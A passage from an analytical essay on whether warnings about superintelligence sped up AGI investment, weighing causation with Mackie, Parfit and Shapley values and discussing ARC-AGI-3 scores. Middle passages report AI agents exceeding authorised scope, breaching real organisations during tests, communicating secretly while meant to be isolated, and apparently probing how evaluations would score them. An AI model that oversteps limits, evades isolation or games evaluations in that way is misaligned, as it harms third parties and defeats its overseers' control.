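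On the second premise, critics have much better evidence about promises than about warnings. Hanna and Bender open with Masayoshi Son, the head of SoftBank, announcing the Stargate computing project beside Donald Trump in January 2025. Son said that AGI was "coming very, very soon" and would solve problems nobody had imagined solving, a promise that included no warning. AI Now recalls that the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on its Strategic Computing Initiative in the 1980s because it hoped for new military abilities and worried about Japan. That suggests that a promise and a rival can be enough to persuade a government to spend public money.

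OpenAI and Microsoft did not use danger to sell chatbots in their launch announcements. Altman presented ChatGPT as an early demo with limitations, and Microsoft compared AI with the personal computer. The claim that danger sells AI is more plausible for governments, which often want dangerous things because they are dangerous. AI Now's strongest argument is that warnings feed the idea of an arms race in which the United States must keep powerful AI from China.

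Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold, poorly supported claims. They think existential risk scenarios "resemble the characteristics of hypes", but they also list what the warnings have led to. The president of the European Commission repeated the extinction warning in a speech to the EU parliament in 2023, and a year later the Commission appointed Bengio to chair a working group on its code of practice for general-purpose AI. In California, the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement, helped draft SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety testing and made large developers legally liable.

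OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which would be odd if they regarded talk of catastrophe as free publicity. A critic can reply that the governor vetoed the bill, so the companies kept the publicity and gave up little for it. That reply is fair for 2024 but weaker for Europe, where the code of practice went ahead.

The critics also disagree about what fear does to regulation. Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper?* (2024), which presents an argument by the political scientist Milton Mueller, says the myth of an all-powerful AGI fosters a climate of fear that can lead to "overregulation". *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a journal article with nearly the same title as Mueller's paper, calls AGI an "illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance". By contrast, AI Now says the supposed inevitability of AGI gives governments an excuse to do nothing.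 Hanna and Bender say promises of AGI helped motivate the ten-year ban on state AI regulation that the House of Representatives had just passed.

Separating promises from warnings makes these effects easier to reconcile. SB 1047 came out of warnings, and the proposed ban on state rules came out of promises. Treating the two as one myth hides this difference, which matters to anyone deciding whether to publish a warning. Mueller's argument does suggest how companies could gain even from strict rules, since he expects such rules to centralise control over the digital economy and stifle competition. A large company can afford compliance lawyers that a new rival can't.

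Many of the people who warned about superintelligence, including Good and Bostrom, had no AI product to sell. Musk and Altman later sold AI, but they published their warnings before OpenAI existed, when they had not yet started building a product to advertise. Commercial motives could more easily explain why company heads kept repeating the warnings after 2022.

Hinton left Google partly because he noticed that he censored himself while he worked there. But he also told Lazarus that he wanted to say how responsible Google had been, and that this would be "much more credible" if he had left. He blamed Microsoft for forcing Google to release its chatbots. Hinton had no product to promote when he warned about extinction, but he praised his former employer in the same interview, and he seems to have been sincere about both.

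These replies don't refute the claim about effects, because a warning from someone with nothing to sell can still help a company that sells AI. Supporting the claim would require an example of an investor or official who acted on a warning but would not have acted on a promise. AI Now asserts that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry, and cites an interview in which Hinton explains his fears. But Hinton sped up the industry by building neural networks, so his example doesn't show that warnings had that effect.

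Warnings may also delay AI releases, though this effect is hard to isolate. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The test results caused that delay, but a company that had never heard the risk arguments might not have thought to run such tests or to hold back a product over the results.

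### A test with AGI in its name

The name of the ARC-AGI-3 test already contained the frame, whereas the dispute over advertising rests on the assumption that somebody attaches the frame after seeing the result. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, released the test in March 2026. It puts an AI system into small, unfamiliar games without instructions, all of which people can solve. Bareis and colleagues trace this kind of contest between people and machines back to Turing's imitation game, and note that researchers have kept staging it with games since.

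At the release, the best score by a leading model was 0.5%. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached about 30%. On 3 September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the model scored 62.7% on one harness and 99.9% on another. A harness is the software that feeds a model each new screen and passes on its moves. The first, which the foundation calls Standard, is the same for every company's model. The second uses features that OpenAI designed for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task.

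OpenAI said in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3", a claim that relies on the higher figure. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to use when comparing models, and said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. The Next Web ran the headline *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026). Marcus disputed that Astra is AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026).

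The Next Web's point explains the gap of 37 points between the two scores, but not the other 62.7. On the harness meant for fair comparison, Astra still scored about twice as high as Opus 5 had six weeks earlier. Whether the extra 37 points should count depends on what someone wants to know. A researcher comparing models should leave them out, because rival models didn't have OpenAI's features. Someone asking what machines can now do has less reason to leave them out, since nobody would disqualify a person for keeping notes. But if OpenAI had tuned those features to this particular test, they would show little about other tasks.

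Yudkowsky's point about easy tasks also applies here. A saturated test means that AI has improved, that the test was easier than its designers thought, or both. Claude Opus 5 had already scored 97.5% on the first version, ARC-AGI-1, and observers did not agree then either that AGI had arrived. François Chollet, who designed that version, has said that AGI will be here when nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. By that standard, one saturated test is weak evidence that AGI has arrived, which is consistent with the foundation's refusal to call Astra AGI.

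None of these positions depends on a warning about superintelligence. OpenAI had a model to sell and Marcus had doubted such models for years, so each could have predicted the other's response before seeing a score. The foundation's position is the most interesting of the four. It gains attention from having AGI in the name of its test, but it declined to read the result as AGI when doing so would have brought it the most publicity.

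The agent break-ins of 2026 divided people in a similar way, but here the warnings supplied one of the readings. Musk and Altman spoke of the singularity after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed its models' breaches of three real organisations to misconfigured evaluations. A company that wanted its products to look frighteningly powerful would have had little reason to choose such a narrow reading, though a company worried about lawsuits would. METR, which tests AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack and found evidence for both readings. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation would score them, which makes the attack look like a product of the test. But about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages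 and files when OpenAI believed they were isolated from each other, and about 700 of them joined in. A badly configured test can explain how the agents communicated, but not why so many took part.

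## How to divide credit and blame between writing and demonstrations

Even if AI demonstrations and warnings about superintelligence reinforced each other, as the combined account holds, people would still disagree about how much of the investment in AGI to attribute to the warnings. Some of this disagreement is about facts, but some could remain even if everyone agreed on the facts, because when causes combine there is more than one reasonable way to measure what each contributed.

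### An invented example

Suppose that investment in AGI depends on whether people have read the warnings and whether they have seen striking demonstrations. These invented figures show investment above its usual level, in billions of dollars:

| | No demonstrations | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| No writing | 0 | 30 |
| Writing | 5 | 90 |

A cause's counterfactual influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Removing the demonstrations lowers the total from 90 to 5, a loss of 85. Removing the writing instead lowers it from 90 to 30, a loss of 60. The two losses add up to 145, which is more than the original 90.

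The arithmetic is right. The separate effects of the two causes add up to 35, so the other 55 of the 90 appears only when both are present. Removing either cause eliminates all of that 55, so adding the two losses counts it twice.

Three people can read the table correctly and still disagree about how much the warnings contributed. A critic of the warnings can attribute 60 of the 90, or two thirds, to them. A defender can answer that the warnings would have raised only 5 by themselves. A third person might divide the 90 in proportion to what each cause does alone, which makes the warnings responsible for about 13.

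### Causes that work only in combination

Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, considered a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could have started one. It was not sufficient either, because a fire also needed something flammable nearby and no sprinkler in the right place. Mackie argued that the short circuit was part of a sufficient set of conditions, and that the rest of the set would not have started the fire without it. He called such a part an inus condition, an "insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient".

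In this sense the warnings could have caused the AI boom even though Good's 1965 paper started nothing like it. The conditions that were together sufficient for the boom might have included the warnings, impressive demonstrations, cheap computing power and rich people willing to gamble. Good's paper shows that writing alone was not sufficient, but a cause doesn't have to be sufficient by itself.

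Mackie's account suits events that either happen or don't, whereas investment comes in amounts. In the invented example, either cause alone would raise investment above its usual level, but raising it by 50 takes both. A defender and a critic of the warnings can therefore both be right, if the defender means that the boom would have happened without the warnings and the critic means that it would have been smaller.

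The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) explains a well-known objection to Mackie's definition of a cause, which concerns two effects of one cause. Factory hooters in Manchester sound at five o'clock, and a moment later workers in London go home. With suitable background conditions, the Manchester hooters form part of a set that is sufficient for the Londoners to leave, so they are a cause under Mackie's definition. Mackie saw the problem and thought his definition lacked a condition that causes be prior to their effects, meaning roughly that someone could in principle prevent the effect by preventing the cause. The Manchester hooters fail this condition, because silencing them wouldn't keep anyone in London at work.

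Progress in computing could have led some people to write warnings about AI and others to found laboratories. In that case, the warnings might regularly come before the laboratories without causing any of them. Altman praised Bostrom's book ten months before OpenAI opened, but his existing interest in AI could explain both the praise and the founding.

Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many cases of a disease each cause is responsible for. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, describe diseases as the result of component causes that together make up a sufficient cause. They give hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer, per 100,000 people per year:

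| | Don't drink alcohol | Drink alcohol |
|---|---|---|
| Don't smoke | 1 | 3 |
| Smoke | 4 | 12 |

Among people who both smoke and drink, not smoking would cut the rate from 12 to 3, so 75% of their cases are attributable to smoking. Not drinking would cut it from 12 to 4, so 67% are attributable to alcohol. These shares add up to 142%. Rothman and Greenland say such totals have "no upper limit", because one case can have many causes.

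Rothman and Greenland also describe an argument that went wrong for this reason. In the 1970s scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that exposures at work cause as much as 40% of cancer. Critics added up the shares due to smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and said that much less than 40% was left. Rothman and Greenland call this a fallacy. Someone would make the same mistake by arguing that faster chips and Microsoft's fear of falling behind Google explain most of the investment in AI, so the warnings can explain only the remainder.

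Which cause looks important also depends on the comparison. Chickens develop yellow shanks only if they have certain genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains will think the trait is genetic, because only one strain develops it. A farmer who keeps only that strain, and feeds yellow corn to some birds and white corn to others, will attribute it to diet. If the combined account is right, someone who compares investors who all watched AlphaGo will find that their views differed because of what they had read earlier. Someone who follows a group of Bostrom's readers from 2014 to 2023 will find that the demonstrations changed their views.

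People also tend to credit the most recent cause. In Rothman and Greenland's example, a light switch seems to be the only cause of the light because the wiring has been in place for years. ChatGPT is easy to see as the switch, but the writing about superintelligence may have been part of the wiring, which can't produce light without power. That would explain why the writing had so little effect for decades.

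The component model is less helpful for assigning blame. Rothman and Greenland think there is no reasonable way to divide responsibility for yellow shanks between genes and diet. They also conclude that 100% of any disease is environmental, because every disease has some environmental cause. In the same sense, 100% of AI investment is due to electricity, but that doesn't help anyone decide whom to praise or blame. To decide that, people have to choose which conditions to treat as background, and they can reasonably choose differently.

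### Why not give everyone a share?

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) argues that dividing credit into shares that add up to the total can lead people to make terrible decisions. In his example, rising water has trapped 100 miners, and it takes four people standing on a platform to lift them out. Four people are ready to do it. You can join them as a fifth, or go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself. If you join, your share is a fifth of the 100 lives, or 20, which is more than ten. But the other four would have saved the miners without you, so your joining saves no one and the ten people die.

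The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose only you and three others can reach the platform, and you could instead save 50 people elsewhere. Your share of the 100 miners is 25, so you leave to save the 50, and all the miners die.

Parfit's alternative is to compare everything that would happen if you acted with everything that would happen if you didn't, even if other people's acts are also part of the cause. Each of the four necessary rescuers therefore saves 100 lives, with the help of the others. In the invented investment example, the writing's influence is 60 and the demonstrations' influence is 85, and these need not add up to 90.

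This works well for someone deciding what to do, but it is no use for dividing a prize or a bill, since everyone claims nearly all of it. It can also go wrong when several people use it at once. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who each have $1,000 to donate. If they jointly fund a project that costs $2,000, they produce 15 units of good. If they fund separate projects, they produce 10 units each, or 20 in total. Each can claim all 15 units from the joint project, because it would fail if either of them withdrew. Donors who want the greatest counterfactual influence will therefore choose the joint project, even though it does less good.

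Parfit thinks people in cases like this one should also ask whether they belong to a group that could have produced a better result by acting differently together. That helps only if Alice can persuade Bob.

### The Shapley value

Sempere prefers the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. It divides a joint result among contributors by averaging what each adds over every order in which they could join. The invented investment example has two orders:

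- If the writing comes first, it adds 5 and the demonstrations add 85.
- If the demonstrations come first, they add 30 and the writing adds 60.

The writing's share is the average of 5 and 60, or 32.5, and the demonstrations' share is the average of 85 and 30, or 57.5. The shares add up to 90. With two causes, the rule assigns each the amount it would have produced alone plus half of the extra 55.

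Sempere defends the rule as the only formula that meets a few simple conditions: the shares add up to the total, equivalent contributors get equal shares, a contributor who never changes anything gets nothing, and the order in which contributors arrive doesn't matter. The rule is attractive in the AI case because people are tempted to give all the credit either to the early writers or to the latest product.

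The rule is much less suitable for decisions, although Sempere recommends it for them. It credits each of the five rescuers on Parfit's platform with 20 lives, so a rescuer who compared those 20 with the ten they could save elsewhere would make the mistake Parfit warned about. Sempere allows for what contributors would otherwise have done, which helps. But if the other four rescuers will go whatever you do, you only need to know what difference joining them would make.

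The split also depends on a choice about who counts as a contributor. In one of Sempere's examples, an Indian state vaccinates 3 million people, and a charity's reminders raise the number to 3.5 million. For the same work, the charity's share is 250,000 people if the government counts as one contributor, but about 45,000 if ten government organisations were all necessary and each counts separately. In the AI case, if writing and demonstrations are both necessary and each counts as one contributor, the writing gets half. If the demonstrations depended on ten separate technical advances, all necessary and each counted as a contributor, the writing gets an eleventh.

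*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, an essay on a forum about effective charity, calls the Shapley value "indisputably correct" for situations that involve cooperation. Many people who warned about superintelligence were not cooperating with the companies and wanted them to stop. The formula still produces numbers for opponents, but splitting the extra 55 equally is harder to defend as fair when the two sides never agreed to produce anything together.

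Finally, the invented example treats writing and demonstrations as separate, but the writing may have helped cause the demonstrations. Suppose that without the writing, the system that impresses people has only a 50% chance of being built. Removing the writing then leaves an expected investment of 15 instead of 30, so the writing's counterfactual influence rises from 60 to 75. This matters because Yudkowsky helped DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, get started by introducing its founders to Thiel.

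### A second source of the same frame

The calculation so far assumes that people could have learned to see demonstrations as steps toward AGI only from warnings about superintelligence. But Legg learned to expect AGI from Kurzweil's hopeful book, and companies that wanted to build AGI said publicly that it was coming.

For simplicity, suppose the result is 1 if there is a demonstration and at least one source of the frame (the warnings or optimistic writing about AGI), and 0 otherwise. If the warnings are the only source, removing them takes the result from 1 to 0, so their counterfactual influence is 1. Their Shapley share is one half, because adding them raises the result to 1 only if the demonstration is already there, which is true in one of the two possible orders.

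With optimistic writing as a second source, removing the warnings changes nothing, so their counterfactual influence falls to zero. There are now six orders:

| Order of joining | What completes the result |
|---|---|
| Demonstration, warnings, optimistic writing | Warnings |
| Demonstration, optimistic writing, warnings | Optimistic writing |
| Warnings, demonstration, optimistic writing | Demonstration |
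| Warnings, optimistic writing, demonstration | Demonstration |
| Optimistic writing, demonstration, warnings | Demonstration |
| Optimistic writing, warnings, demonstration | Demonstration |

The Shapley shares are one sixth for the warnings, one sixth for the optimistic writing and two thirds for the demonstration. The warnings have lost most of their share, although their text is unchanged.

Writing did matter, because although the warnings and the optimistic writing each have a counterfactual influence of zero, the result disappears if both are removed. Counting all the writing as one contributor gives it half the credit, whereas counting the two kinds separately gives them a third in total. Someone could therefore make writers look unimportant by dividing them into smaller and smaller groups.

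Mackie's cricket example shows why the demonstration is necessary while neither kind of writing is. A team's wicket-keeper, the fielder who stands behind the batsman, is also a good batsman, and he gets injured. The team misses his batting, and his substitute drops a catch he would have taken. Either setback would have been enough to lose the match, but both depended on his injury, so without it the team would have won. The demonstration likewise belongs to both sufficient sets. Mackie thought that calling something the cause often implies that no sufficient set without it was present. The warnings don't meet that condition, because the demonstration and the other kind of writing form a sufficient set without them.

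Under a more forgiving legal test, something is a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of existing conditions that was sufficient for the result, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The warnings and the optimistic writing both pass, though they might not both pass for a particular person. If Legg had already accepted the premise from Kurzweil before he came across any warnings, the warnings were at most a backup in his case. Philosophers call this preemption, and Strevens (2007) argues that Mackie's theory can handle it as it stands.

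The answer therefore depends mainly on the dependence premise, that people would not have read the demonstrations as steps toward AGI without the warnings. This premise can be given a probability instead of being treated as true or false. If there is a 50% chance that optimistic writing would have been enough to produce that reading, the warnings' expected counterfactual influence is one half and their expected Shapley share is one third.

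### Did Yudkowsky do more than anyone?

Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. Suppose DeepMind would have failed if Yudkowsky had not introduced its founders to Thiel. It would also have failed without Legg, without Hassabis and probably without Thiel's money, so all four would have the same counterfactual influence on DeepMind's success. The Shapley value would give each of them a quarter of the credit, so neither measure would rank Yudkowsky above the other three.

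Yudkowsky could still rank first overall if he was hard to replace on several occasions, which is roughly what Altman claimed. But Musk and Altman had both read Bostrom, and Legg had read Kurzweil, so other writers could have done much of Yudkowsky's persuading. His hardest contribution to replace may have been the introduction, which owed little to his writing.

His defenders can say that people would have pursued AGI anyway. The most favorable version of this argument is Sempere's example of Newton and Leibniz. Each invented calculus independently, so it would have been invented even if one of them had not done so, but it would be strange to give neither any credit.

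It is equally strange to excuse people for harm because others would have caused it anyway. Sempere imagines that ten people each copy GPT-2, one of OpenAI's early language models, and release it freely. The first release causes all the damage, so none of the ten makes any difference, given what the others do. The Shapley value assigns each person a tenth of the damage. Parfit reaches a similar conclusion about two people who shoot the same victim at the same time, when either shot alone would have killed him. He says an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together cause harm.

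But Parfit excuses some people who act when the harm is already coming. Suppose X has tricked someone into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y can save another person's life by doing something that also kills the victim at once, without pain, and does it only because the victim is about to die anyway. He thinks X is the real murderer and Y has done the right thing.

Given this comparison, we can ask anyone who says that AGI was coming anyway whether they would have published if it had not been. A writer who saw well-funded companies promising AGI, and published a warning to get people working on safety, is in something like Y's position. Yudkowsky's 1996 essay in favour of hastening the singularity was not a response to companies racing to build AGI.

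Parfit's rule for identifying who is responsible also shifts attention to the companies. He says the people who together cause a harm are the smallest group who could have prevented it by all acting differently. If both kinds of writing were available, the developers who built and displayed the systems could have prevented the result by themselves, while the writers would have had to hold back together. On that reading, the writers aren't in the group. This probably understates their responsibility, since people who knowingly encourage a dangerous project can deserve some blame even if it would go ahead without them.

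### Causing, hastening, foreseeing and being to blame

The dispute is often about when AGI would have happened, but someone who says it would have happened anyway may be talking only about whether it would. The epidemiologists Rothman and Greenland count something as a cause of a disease if, without it, the disease would not have occurred "until some later time". Greenland and Robins add that where timing matters, direct measures of the effect on timing may be more relevant than any fraction of cases. Altman's claim is also about timing, since he used the word "accelerate".

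Suppose the investment boom began in 2023 and would have begun in 2026 without the warnings. By 2030 the two histories might look much the same, and the warnings would have had no effect on whether the boom happened. But they would have given researchers three fewer years to learn how to control the systems. How much that matters depends on what researchers would have done with the time. If most safety research requires advanced models, three years without them might have produced little.

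A writer can also hasten something without being able to foresee it. Good could not have known in 1965 who would found a laboratory half a century later. By 2008, Hanson's UberTool example had given anyone following the debate a reason to expect such a laboratory, and OpenAI, founded in 2015, was a real case.

Blame usually depends on what a writer was trying to do, what alternatives there were, and what other people freely chose, as well as on what the writer caused and foresaw. Altman read Bostrom's warning and then helped found a laboratory to build AGI. Smoking Robot observes that Yudkowsky seems to have wanted nothing to do with the move toward AGI that Altman credited him with creating. In everyday speech, to harm someone usually means to be the chief or immediate cause of the harm, which points to the founders. Parfit deliberately drops this requirement, because for someone deciding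 what to do, a harm matters just as much when it comes about through several other people.

Whether blame is the right word also depends on how AGI turns out. Good wanted someone to build an ultraintelligent machine early, so if he sped up progress, he might have been pleased. Only someone who thinks faster progress has been harmful has a reason to blame the warnings for it.

### Counting the good

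Anyone who blames the warnings for speeding up AGI should apply the same standard in crediting them with their other effects. The warnings drew people into research on controlling AI and contributed to the European code of practice and California's vetoed safety bill. Some defenders also argue that laboratories founded by people who worried about AI are better than the ones that would otherwise have led the field. That is possible, but the founders' early safeguards have not lasted well, so the advantage may be smaller than it looked in 2015.

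These benefits came from combined causes too, as Bengio's change of mind after ChatGPT suggests. Suppose, then, that safety work needs both a demonstration and a warning, and that optimistic writing can't replace the warning, since a reader who expects only abundance has little reason to study how to keep control. In the simple example with both kinds of writing present, the results are:

| Result | What it needs | Warnings' counterfactual influence | Warnings' Shapley share |
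|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in AGI | A demonstration, and either kind of writing | 0 | 1/6 |
| Safety work | A demonstration and the warnings | 1 | 1/2 |

If these assumptions are right, the warnings made no difference to the investment but were essential to the safety work. This is probably the best defence of the warnings, and it relies on other sources being able to supply the hope that drove investment more easily than the fear that drove safety work.

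The assumption that safety work depended on the warnings may be wrong. If concern about AI would have arisen anyway, as evalu argued, then the warnings had little effect on whether people worried, and their remaining effect was on how well people thought about the problem. A defender can't excuse the warnings from blame for the investment on the grounds that it would have happened anyway, then ignore that possibility when crediting them with the safety research.

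The two results also can't be subtracted from each other, because the zeros and ones record whether something happened, not whether a safety institute makes up for a faster race. That depends on how dangerous AGI is and how much the research reduces the danger, and people disagree about both even more than about the history.

### Deciding whether to publish a warning

Parfit's comparison is the right one for someone deciding whether to publish a warning now, because they need to know what will happen if they publish and what will happen if they don't. Dividing credit and blame for past events doesn't help them decide.

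The figures from the first invented example can show how the answer varies. Suppose that if somebody else supplies the same frame, the new warning adds nothing to investment. If nobody else does, it adds 5 without a demonstration and 60 with one. The expected addition to investment is:

chance that nobody else supplies the frame × (chance of no demonstration × 5 + chance of a demonstration × 60)

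| Situation | Chance that nobody else supplies the frame | Chance of a striking demonstration | Expected addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few people discuss AGI and progress is slow | 70% | 20% | 11.2 |
| Few people discuss AGI but striking results are coming | 70% | 100% | 42 |
| Companies advertise AGI and striking results are common | 5% | 100% | 3 |

In this example, a warning speeds things up most if it appears just before striking results and few other people are ready to explain what the results mean. Bostrom may have been in roughly that position when he published in 2014. He could hardly have known it, since the people best placed to predict a demonstration usually work for the company preparing it. Because a warning stays in print, its author has to consider the demonstrations of the next ten or twenty years as well as those of the next few months.

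Once companies tell everyone that AGI is near, another warning is less likely to speed up investment. Investors in San Francisco have heard the prediction many times, but an official elsewhere could still learn from the warning that AGI might give a country a decisive advantage.

If each writer expects somebody else to supply the frame, all of them may publish, as in Sempere's example of the ten people copying GPT-2. Parfit would have them consider the combined effect of their actions. But even if everyone who fears AGI agreed to keep quiet, the companies would go on promoting it, and the agreement would mostly remove the warnings about its dangers. In the simple example, investment would stay the same and the safety work would end.

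Writers also choose what to put in a warning. The companies already tell people that AGI is coming and will be enormously powerful, so an essay that mainly repeats this does little for safety and might persuade a few readers to join the race. The companies have less reason to explain how people could lose control of AGI, or what a government could require before anyone builds it.
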